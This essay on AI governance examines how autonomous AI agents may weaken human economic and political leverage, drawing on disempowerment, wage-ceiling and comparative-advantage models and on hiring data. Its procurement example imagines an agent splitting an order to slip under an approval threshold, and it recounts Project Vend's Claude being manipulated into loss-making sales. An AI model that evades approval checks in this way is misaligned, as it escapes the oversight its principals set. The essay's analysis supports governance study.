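# Keeping Power Balanced Between People and AI as Tools Become Autonomous Agents

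## Power, safeguards and the difference between a tool and an agent

The balance of power between people and artificial intelligence is a subject in AI governance, the study of how societies direct and restrain AI. It concerns whether people can keep influencing their economies and governments as AI systems take over more work and decisions. People have some of that influence because they vote, legislate, sue and supervise, and the rest because firms and states cannot run without them. Most of these arrangements are based on the assumption that a person switches on, directs and answers for each machine, but companies now sell AI systems that don't fit that description well.

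Purchasing in an ordinary firm shows what changes when a tool becomes an agent. Suppose a company makes window frames and buys aluminium every month. Its buyer enters the order book into a forecasting program, which only estimates how many tonnes the factory will need. She decides whether to believe the estimate, calls several suppliers, negotiates price and delivery, signs the order and passes the invoice to a colleague, who pays it. Later, the company installs an agent. A manager tells it to keep the factory supplied within budget and gives it the stock records, an email account and authority to pay. The agent tracks stock, chooses suppliers, negotiates with them, places the order, checks the invoice against the delivery and pays. The manager may not learn about any of this until the end of the month.

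Vendors already sell most of the components of autonomous procurement. Lagonsin (2026), in *Levelpath launches Ranger AI for autonomous procurement*, described a platform that its maker says can run purchasing from the first request through to payment, with people overseeing selected decisions. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, while companies work out how much authority to give the software. These trade-press accounts rely on vendors' claims, so they are better evidence of what is for sale than of how well it works. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026), 25% of US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue used generative AI somewhere between request and payment, and another 48% were considering it. These figures cover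 all generative AI, so the share using agents is presumably smaller.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes people as disempowered when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Power is the ability to do these things. Leverage is one source of power: the ability to change what others do because they need something you can withhold. The window company has leverage over its suppliers because they want its order. The buyer has a little leverage over the company because purchasing stops if she stops working. A tool is an AI system that does a bounded task when a person asks and leaves the next step to that person, as the forecasting program does. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, which here is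 the company.

The principal is not always the one who made the request. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's user as the human or AI that issues the initial request. If the purchasing agent asks a second agent to check a supplier's credit, the second agent's user is software. The company whose money is at stake is still the principal for the purchase, but it is two steps removed from the credit check.

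### Agency as a matter of degree

The window company's two systems are far apart, and many real products fall between them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) therefore grades systems on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5.

Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. At A.0, a system acts only as its principal dictates. At A.3, it does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4, it does everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5, nobody oversees or controls it. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and cause changes in it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. Their efficacy score combines how much control a system has within its environment with how consequential that environment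 is. The environment can be simulated, mediated (people must act on the output before anything happens) or physical. Limited control in a physical environment scores E.3, the same as intermediate control in a mediated one.

Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single goal directly (GC.1), through balancing and sequencing many subgoals (GC.4), to generating new goals without limit (GC.5). One proxy for it is how long a person would need to do the same task. Generality is the range of work a system can do, from one game (G.1) to every cognitive task people perform (G.5).

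Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the scales to four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; Waymo, a self-driving car; and two language models. Newer language models have long since overtaken those two, so their rows illustrate the method but are a poor guide to current systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
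| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with software tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four systems in the table, but it can only drive, so drivers might lose their leverage while accountants and civil servants keep theirs. A system needs generality as well as autonomy and efficacy to threaten people's influence across a whole economy.

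The forecasting program would rate near the bottom of all these scales. The purchasing agent might be rated A.3 or A.4 and perhaps GC.4, with generality no higher than Waymo's. Its efficacy is hard to rate because a bank transfer fits neither the mediated environment, since no human has to carry it out, nor the physical one, since it moves no object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer their matrix as a rough heuristic, but this gap matters because much economic power consists of digital acts that bind people immediately, such as payments, signatures and account closures.

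A system's profile also changes with what people connect to it. In an experiment called Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the firm Andon Labs put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small office shop. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces Claude's instructions, which were to make a profit on goods bought from wholesalers and to count as bankrupt if the balance fell below $0. Claude was good at finding suppliers. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked for a brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch specialities. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, it lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a tiny fraction of their price. For the second phase, Anthropic added a system for tracking customers and suppliers and let the model always see what each item had cost. The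 shop then became profitable, though people could still manipulate the model. Anthropic had also switched to stronger models, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the added software.

### What a system can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability from its autonomy, which the word "autonomous" tends to conflate. Capability is how well the agent performs. They define autonomy as how far its developers have designed it to operate without its user, and they treat this as a design decision. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent that only does arithmetic has a lot of autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background.

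"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" describes five levels of autonomy, defined by the role left to the user. Suppose a buyer at a window company uses an agent to make a purchase. As an operator, she would run the purchase herself and ask the agent for help with tasks such as comparing quotes. As a collaborator, she would divide the work with the agent and could take over any part. As a consultant, she would give preferences and comments while the agent planned and carried out the purchase. As an approver, she would sign off on particular steps. As an observer, she would watch a log and keep an off switch. Between the first level and the last, she would lose almost all her influence over what the company buys, even though the agent's model, software and abilities stayed the same.

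*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that most evaluations of autonomy, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, still rely on capability benchmarks. It follows Feng and colleagues in calling for tests of how much user involvement an agent requests. On the engineering side, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) finds no systematic account of the design tactics for raising or lowering an agent's autonomy.

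People tend to give agents more authority as they come to trust them. Vladimir Keil, who runs Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents, described how this usually happens in an interview reported in Chinese by 鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. He said no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. At first, a person approves each round of bargaining on deals of $10,000 or $20,000. Customers then let the agent complete purchases alone, first for thousands of dollars and later for hundreds of thousands, but they keep an engineer involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Because Keil sells these agents, his account is partly a sales pitch.

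Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides better figures, drawn from the company's own records. New users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, but if it depended on capability alone, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many had switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. The data cover one company's customers, mostly programmers,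 over a few months ending in early 2026.

Permission is a real barrier to what an AI can do, separate from its ability. People can set that barrier where they like, but it is less clear whether they can keep it there. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to be outcompeted by firms that hand authority over to AI. If they are right, the market will push all companies toward giving AI more autonomy, even though each is free to choose its own level.

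### Safeguards people use and safeguards they merely have

From here on, "safeguard" means any economic or institutional arrangement that keeps people able to influence outcomes as AI grows more capable. Explicit safeguards are ones people use on purpose, such as voting, regulation, lawsuits or boycotts. An implicit safeguard is the influence people have only because firms and states need their work, taxes or cooperation.

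The window company had both explicit and implicit safeguards before the agent arrived. If its cheapest supplier poisoned a river, the explicit safeguards were that customers could boycott the company and a regulator could fine the supplier. But the company's buyer might also delay the order or mention it to a journalist, and the company had to tolerate some of that because it needed a buyer. Nobody designed her reluctance as a check on the company, and it would disappear with her job without anyone voting to remove it.

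Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit "alignment" between society's large systems and what people want. They make six claims. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve human preferences today, though nothing guarantees that they will. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately and partly because they run on human labour and thought. If they come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively. Failure in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its money to win favourable regulation and then profits from it. If several systems together drift far enough from what people want, people end up disempowered, perhaps to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive. None of this requires machines to rebel or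 their abilities to leap suddenly.

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for a machine-learning conference, makes the same case through a chain of reasoning supported by historical examples. The argument depends most on its third claim, that both implicit and explicit safeguards weaken when reliance on people falls. This is close to true by definition for implicit safeguards. A sceptic can dispute it for explicit ones, since a ballot counts the same whoever does the nation's work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments have honoured ballots partly because they needed the people casting them. They also remark that implicit safeguards are hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without them. This is a reason for worry, but it also makes direct evidence scarce.

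Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. They may live comfortably on investments or public payments while AI systems make a growing proportion of economic decisions, and output figures would still look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or that markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only people depend on. Relative disempowerment matters even to someone who cares only about living standards, because people with little influence have few ways to protect theirs.

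### Two balances

Influence that most people lose may pass to AI systems or to other people, and discussions often conflate the two. Kulveit and colleagues observe that economists have mostly worried about AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and they ask for equal attention to power effectively handed to the AI systems themselves.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) expect differences in power between people to depend on whether they can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. First, a person with a thousand agents is more like an employer with a workforce than a worker with a better tool. Second, agents compete directly by bidding and bargaining against one another, so the stronger agent's owner may win a contest that people once settled by their own skill.

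Suppose a window company has an excellent AI purchasing agent and its supplier, a family-run smelter, has none. The smelter's owners lose money to the window company's owners. Power has shifted from some people to others, but people still hold all of it. If the smelter then gets an equally good agent, the two firms are evenly matched again, but two machines now settle the price of aluminium, and neither firm's managers may be able to explain the result. The second agent restores the balance between the firms but strains the balance between people and AI. The reverse can also happen. If a government allowed only a few licensed bodies to run agents, it might keep AI systems well supervised but leave everyone else at the mercy of the licensees.

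Agents can also narrow gaps between people. PYMNTS reported that Ramp, which sells purchasing software, says its agents give small firms the kind of price data a Fortune 500 company might use. Sharp and colleagues take that possibility seriously and think the outcome depends on who gets access and on what terms.

### Six assumptions

Safeguards designed for tools tend to depend on six assumptions. All six hold for the forecasting program, but some may fail for the purchasing agent, depending on how the company has set it up.

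1. A person starts each act. The buyer opens the forecasting program when she wants a figure. An agent with a standing goal acts when conditions call for it: Lagonsin mentions agents that monitor suppliers and contracts continuously. Rules that look for a human decision behind each act may find only an instruction that someone gave months earlier.

2. Acts come at a pace people can follow. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for close human oversight. There are early signs of the difficulty in Anthropic's records, where people were involved in some form in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic's explanation is partly that approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply.

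3. An identifiable person answers for them. When the buyer signs a bad contract, everyone knows whose signature it is. When her company's agent relies on another firm's agent, which runs on a third firm's model, the blame is harder to place. Feng and colleagues list this difficulty of tracing accountability among the main concerns about autonomous AI.

4. The system needs human work beside it. Keil estimates that about 80% of the substantive work of purchasing happens outside the company's record systems; a single $8,000 order of aluminium may have behind it 30 meetings and 500 emails. A forecasting program leaves all of that to people, and their bargaining power with it. An agent that reads and writes the emails does not.

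5. It neither holds nor spends resources for its own ends. The assumption has two parts, and agents on sale today mostly strain the first. Claude held a balance and spent it in Project Vend, but Anthropic had chosen the end, which was profit. The cheap tungsten cubes show that an agent can waste its principal's money without having any purpose of its own. Kulveit and colleagues raise the further possibility of AI systems that "effectively own themselves", for which they cite a speculative essay.

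6. It can be stopped. Even Feng and colleagues' highest level leaves the user an off switch. A switch is worth less when the acts are hard to undo, though Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its sample irreversible. It is also worth less when the firm has let its buyers go, because then stopping the agent means stopping the factory.

Ordinary software broke several of these assumptions long ago. Trading programs act faster than people can follow, and many warehouses reorder stock automatically when it runs low. The line between tool and agent therefore falls in a different place for each assumption. But a reordering rule starts purchases without being able to negotiate them, and a trading program does not write to suppliers, so people could patch the safeguards one at a time, one industry at a time. A general agent can break most of the six at once, in many industries, which leaves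 fewer intact safeguards to rely on while people repair the others.

### What makes a safeguard feasible

Many proposals for keeping power balanced between people and AI become less convincing once one asks who would carry them out. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI will mostly serve as stopgaps, for two reasons. Limits usually sacrifice something valuable, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They also work poorly unless most countries adopt them, since countries that abstain may grow richer and stronger. These problems suggest four questions to ask about any safeguard. Would it work if people applied it? Do those who must apply it have reason to? Can anyone detect and punish breaches? Will it keep working as AI grows more capable?

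Suppose a company requires a named employee to approve every purchase above $10,000. The rule would work if the employee understood what she was approving and could refuse without penalty. The company has some reason to apply it, since a bad contract costs money, but that reason doesn't extend to harm outside the company, such as the poisoned river. Breaches are fairly easy to hide. An agent under pressure to keep the factory supplied, or a manager in a hurry, can split one $30,000 order into four of $7,500, and only an auditor who compares orders across weeks will see it. The last question is the hardest for this rule. As the agent improves, it will make more proposals and more of them will be right, so each refusal will cost the company more and each approval will get less attention, until the employee may be signing orders without reading them.

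## Human work as a source of bargaining power

An employee who signs orders without reading them no longer checks anything, but she still has leverage if her company needs her for other work. Workers can use their leverage together by striking or alone by quitting. They also spend their wages, and firms compete to supply what they want to buy.

Workers' leverage depends on their employer's next-best alternative. Suppose the window company pays 50 people $200 a day each to quote prices, schedule production and order parts. If they walk out, the factory stops. The company loses $40,000 a day in margin and saves $10,000 in wages, so the strike costs it $30,000 a day. Now suppose a planning tool lets the same staff run twice as much production. If the company can sell the extra windows and doesn't halve the staff instead, a walkout costs it $70,000 a day, so the tool has strengthened the workers'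 position. But if agents could do all 50 jobs for $12,000 a day, a strike would cost the company only the extra $2,000 a day. The staff might keep their jobs at the same pay and still lose over nine tenths of their leverage.

Some tools weaken workers too. If software makes a job easy enough to learn in a week, newcomers can enter more easily, but the people already doing the job become easier to replace. Agents take this much further because employers can copy them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human expertise takes years of training, while a firm can replicate an AI worker for the price of computing. They expect unions to lose leverage as a result, and harmful industries to find competent staff easily, even when people refuse to work for them.

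Employers also tolerate behavior from workers that they need not accept from software. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that most people dislike work, so firms must monitor and reward them, whereas developers could in principle design agents that never shirk. They add that nobody can yet be sure what goals an AI agent has learned. A firm that replaces its staff with agents may therefore still have problems with control, but an agent's independence does not restore any bargaining power to the workers it replaced.

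Wages also support people's influence as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, at around 60%. They describe the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century. Both figures come from 2024 editions of the data, which are too old to show any effect of the agents now on sale. People can spend mainly because they are paid to work. If that pay disappeared and nothing replaced it, shops would have less reason to stock what most people want, and a boycott would cost them less. Agents can weaken consumers' influence even when people keep their money. Hadfield and Koh warn that if AI shoppers err in the same direction, for instance by favouring certain marketplaces, prices may stop reflecting what people want.

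### The wage ceiling

Suppose an agent can do an hour's worth of invoice checking for $4, including supervision and the cost of fixing its mistakes. An employer who pays a person $20 for the same work spends $16 more than she has to, and competitors who switch to the agent can undercut her prices. Because other employers face the same choice, a person who checks invoices no better than the agent will struggle to find anyone willing to pay more than $4 an hour.

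Pay can exceed the ceiling set by the agent's $4 cost if the person does better work, if customers or the law require a human, or if agents are in short supply. A union can't raise the ceiling by bargaining harder, because the employer can still use an agent for $4. A minimum wage can't raise it either, because if the legal minimum is $15, the employer uses the agent and the person doesn't get the job. A law that reserved the job for people would work, at least while the government enforced it, but the worker's leverage would then come from the law.

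*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which machines can do every job, given enough computing resources, or "compute". In the model, the ceiling on an hour's pay is the amount of compute needed to replicate that hour's work, multiplied by what a unit of compute could earn in its best other use. If replicating an hour of invoice checking takes two units and each could earn $2 elsewhere, the ceiling is $4. A better algorithm that needs only one unit would lower it to $2. If compute instead became scarce and each of the two units could earn $5 elsewhere, the ceiling would rise to $10.

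People who can do several kinds of work will move to whichever kind takes machines the most compute, so that work sets the ceiling on their pay. The ceiling also applies to work that nobody has automated. If hotel receptionists earned more than the cost of replicating their work, hotels would automate reception. In Restrepo's account, employers leave some jobs to people because the large supply of workers keeps pay too low to justify using compute.

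### What happens to wages as automation advances

A ceiling on one job matters little if people can move to better ones. Whether they can depends on how much work remains that only people can do and how much machinery they have to work with. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model both. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another.

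Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive and lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. For a fixed stock of capital (machines, buildings and computers), pay first rises with automation and then falls. Labour stays scarce only while the ratio of capital to labour, K/L, exceeds Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Labour therefore stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks if capital and labour are equal, or 10/11 of them if there is ten times as much capital as labour. The fall in pay can be sudden. In one illustration with ten times as much capital as labour, total wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and a drop of about 85% in total wages begins when machines can do around 83% of tasks.

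Investment can postpone or prevent the fall, because extra capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate this race between automation and investment in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Assumption about automation | Result for wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | They keep rising, roughly in step with output |
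| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages collapse even though output growth eventually reaches 18% a year, compared with about 2% under business as usual. All four of their simulations start with a labour share of 66%. Their formulas and starting values imply that the wage falls from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50, a loss of nearly two thirds. After the collapse, an hour of labour earns the same as a unit of capital, so labour's share of income is L/(K + L), where L is labour and K is capital. This share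 shrinks toward zero as capital accumulates.

The results depend heavily on the distribution of hard tasks, which nobody has measured. The simulations also assume competitive markets and a single representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work. That household can lose its wages and still get richer, but a real worker with no savings can't. Workers do better in some extensions of the model. Wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and slower automation can bring workers significant gains, though it reduces output somewhat. But when Korinek and Suh let workers differ, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns ever-higher pay while automation devalues most of the labour force.

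Restrepo's model leads to a similar labour share by a different route. He assumes that machines will eventually be able to do all work at a finite compute cost and that compute will grow without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. He suggests that bottlenecks might include energy, logistics and national security, and that supplementary work might include hospitality, design and the courts. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. Output then grows with compute, pay stays under its ceiling and the labour share goes to zero.

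That limit may be far off. Restrepo puts the economy's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all computers combined. The comparison is crude, since a machine may need far less computation than a whole brain to check an invoice. But it does show that a long-run model in which compute is so plentiful that human work is negligible is a poor guide to the next few years.

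Restrepo's and Korinek and Suh's results on pay are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. A group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the AGI economy must pay them at least as much. The "before" in his proof is an economy in which computers do no work. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages likewise collapse to their level in an economy with no automation. Both models therefore allow pay to climb far above that level as machines make workers more productive, then fall back toward it. Restrepo also finds that total wages can drop at points during the transition if its speed depends on better algorithms rather than more compute.

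### The case from comparative advantage

The best economic argument for continued human work applies even if machines are better than people at everything. It depends only on compute being limited, so that using a machine for one job means giving up another. Benzell and Fradkin introduce the argument in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* with the common comparison of people to ants. Even a vastly superior being might gain by trading with ants if they freed it to do something it valued more.

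Suppose an AI running on one unit of compute can produce 10 units of research or 5 reports an hour, while a person can produce 0.1 units of research or 1 report. The AI is a hundred times as productive at research and five times as productive at reports. In the time it takes to write a report, the AI could produce 2 units of research, while a person could produce only 0.1. If a firm with one unit of compute needs five reports, the AI would take a full hour to write them. If the firm hires five people to write them instead, it also gets 10 units of research from the AI in that hour. The firm gains if it pays each person less than the value of 2 units of research for the hour, and each person gains if they earn more than the value of 0.1.

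Progress can even make the person more valuable. If the machine improves only at research and can now produce 40 units an hour, it could produce 8 units of research in the time it takes to write a report, and the most a firm would pay a person quadruples. People can therefore remain valuable even when machines outperform them at every task. Restrepo agrees that pay stays positive, because human work saves compute.

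The value of a person's work to the firm depends on how the machine's abilities compare with each other. If the machine improves only at reports and can write 50 an hour, each report displaces only 0.2 units of research, and the most a firm would pay for a person's hour falls by nine tenths. The example also omits the compute needed to brief and check a person. If this takes a fifth of an hour, the firm gives up 2 units of research to save 2 and no longer has a reason to hire.

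Restrepo objects to a stronger version of the argument, in which people reserve some essential kind of work for themselves. If reports are a bottleneck, a growing economy needs ever more of them, and a fixed number of people can't write enough, so machines must write them too. Each report costs a machine 2 units of research, which sets the price for everyone. In an economy with 1,000 units of compute, ten people's reports are worth up to 20 units of research an hour, about 0.2% of everything the economy can produce. With 100,000 units of compute, their pay is the same, but their share falls to about 0.002%.

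Workers could live with constant pay if prices also stayed constant, but land and energy can become more expensive if they stay scarce while compute becomes abundant. Suppose a person earns the full 2 units of research an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour day. If machines could produce 40 units of research with the land and energy needed for her daily food and heat, the owner of that land and energy would charge at least 40 units for them. She then couldn't afford to eat, even though she earns the highest wage comparative advantage can offer.

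Korinek and Suh find a version of this problem in their model. When they add a fixed input such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. Labour loses its scarcity after 25 years, although some tasks always remain for people. The shortage holds back investment, and automation eventually outpaces investment. In the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek takes this as far as absolute disempowerment, with superintelligent entities pushing ordinary people below subsistence. Restrepo is less worried. He expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy too, and he shows that the combined total of wages and returns on scarce resources would still rise. That protects people who own some of those resources, which makes ownership as important as work.

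### A job without leverage

Even a comfortable wage is weak evidence of power. The person writing reports might earn 1.9 units of research an hour when the firm would pay at most 2. If she quits, the firm loses 0.1 units an hour. Her pay reflects what her work is worth, but her leverage depends on how much the firm would lose without her, and a close substitute can make that loss tiny at any level of pay.

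The same applies to workers as a whole. Today people and machines depend on each other in production. If every electricity worker stayed home, most other businesses would stop, so a strike can cost society many times the strikers' wages. After full automation, in Restrepo's model, the contributions of people and compute add up. If all ten people in the larger economy above went on strike, it would lose only their 0.002%. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in an AGI world, whereas today's economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

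Supplementary jobs give people little leverage. People may go on working as waiters, musicians and designers, and others may value what they do, but a strike by musicians wouldn't force a government or a large company to change course. Jobs that the law reserves for people provide more leverage. If only humans may serve as judges, judges who refuse to sit can stop the courts. But this leverage depends on an explicit safeguard that a legislature can repeal, so people must keep enough political voice to defend it.

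### What payroll and hiring data show

Economists have found early signs of change in young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, from the same set of firms between January 2021 and June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with. Among workers aged 22–25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the rest grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in data to July 2025.

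Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, with no sign of widespread job loss. The shortfall among young workers comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which workers quit or were dismissed fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether it matters if AI replaces people or complements them. They used Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, which separates requests that hand over a task from those in which the person stays involved. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people often handed tasks over. There was no such decline in occupations where people mostly worked with the model, and workers over 40 in those occupations saw small gains. This fits the idea that complementary tools preserve the need for people, though the classification describes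 how people use one company's model and doesn't identify which firms adopted agents.

Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the junior share of new hires. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, and that it spread through much the same occupations as AI. Software developers rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians near the bottom. The researchers analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the US, UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share by 2025. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often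 indistinguishable from zero.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers estimated remote work could explain as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. It put unemployment among graduates aged 22–27 at 5.6% in March 2026, compared with 4.2% for all workers. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which weakens that argument.

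They also tested the remote-work explanation. Without controls, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work reduced this gap only to 15 points, while controlling for education halved it to 9. With all controls, the gap was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education might be the real cause, or the gap might still be due to AI, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT.

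The two teams measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people employed in each occupation, while Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, measured the share of hires going to juniors. Remote work is a good explanation for why firms now prefer experienced recruits, but it doesn't obviously explain why young people's employment fell most where people hand tasks over to AI. Both teams say their results don't settle the effect of AI.

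Faster work does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. If a tool doubles a programmer's output, her employer can halve its programming staff or keep them all and sell twice as much software. The outcome depends on how many more customers lower prices attract. Studies of actual AI use have so far found little change in employment. Lambert and Schindler cite work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked Danish surveys on AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

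None of this measures bargaining power directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms are adjusting the number of people they employ but not base pay. The wage ceiling could still be binding, because a firm that can use software to do a beginner's work cheaply can stop hiring beginners instead of cutting anyone's pay. Lambert and Schindler also cite a study by Azar and colleagues in which starting pay for junior jobs at exposed firms fell by 6.3%, so the evidence on pay is mixed.

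Fewer openings also weaken people who still have jobs, because a threat to quit is less credible when other jobs are scarce. The drop in departures is consistent with this, though it could equally mean that people are content where they are. Experienced workers may meanwhile be gaining leverage, since fewer beginners today means fewer experienced rivals later. But that gain may not last, because in both Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's, pay can rise for workers whose tasks machines can't yet do, then fall once machines can do them. A better test of leverage would compare what strikers win at firms where agents could carry on the work with what they win at firms where the work would stop.

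## Why governments depend on their citizens

Governments, like employers, depend on people who could refuse to cooperate. They need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and routinely follow rules that no police force could impose on everyone at once. A long tradition in social science holds that governments listen to citizens partly because of this dependence. If that is right, AI agents that take over citizens' work could weaken citizens' influence over the government even if elections continue.

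Kulveit and colleagues apply this tradition to AI. They reason that states can get much of what they need only from their citizens, who can withhold it or supply it slowly and badly. Rulers therefore offer something in return, such as schools, legal rights and a say in government, and they have less reason to keep offering these things if they need citizens less. For the history, Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that relying on their people helped make states more inclusive. A state that wants a motivated army and a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They also cite Margaret Levi's 1988 work to argue that even tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance. Fear can also lead rulers to offer citizens benefits. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, says that industrial countries built their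 welfare states to stave off socialist revolutions.

The premise about what rulers offer in return is the weakest. Medieval lords depended on their peasants' grain and gave them very little for it, and a modern state can conscript soldiers without letting them vote. People can use a ruler's dependence as leverage only if they can refuse together to cooperate and can bear the punishment. If rulers stopped depending on their people, the people would lose one source of influence, though that dependence never guaranteed them any.

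### What agents replace

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. If a third of workers refused to pay, it would lose $20 billion. A tool that makes those workers more productive gives them more leverage if it raises their pay, because they then pay more tax. If agents do most of the work, income shifts from wages to profits, which the government can also tax. But if wage taxes then bring in only $6 billion, the same refusal would lose the government $2 billion, and it would have more to fear from a handful of companies withholding tax than from millions of workers doing so.

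An army program that picks out targets still leaves a soldier to decide whether to fire, but an autonomous drone unit does not. In the past, new weapons have changed which class mattered most in war. Carvalho writes that Japan's samurai, despite their superb swordsmanship, lost their place in society once conscripted peasants with modern rifles and artillery could defeat them. Rifles made rulers depend on large numbers of ordinary men, but armed agents could free them from depending on human soldiers, whether conscripts or elite warriors.

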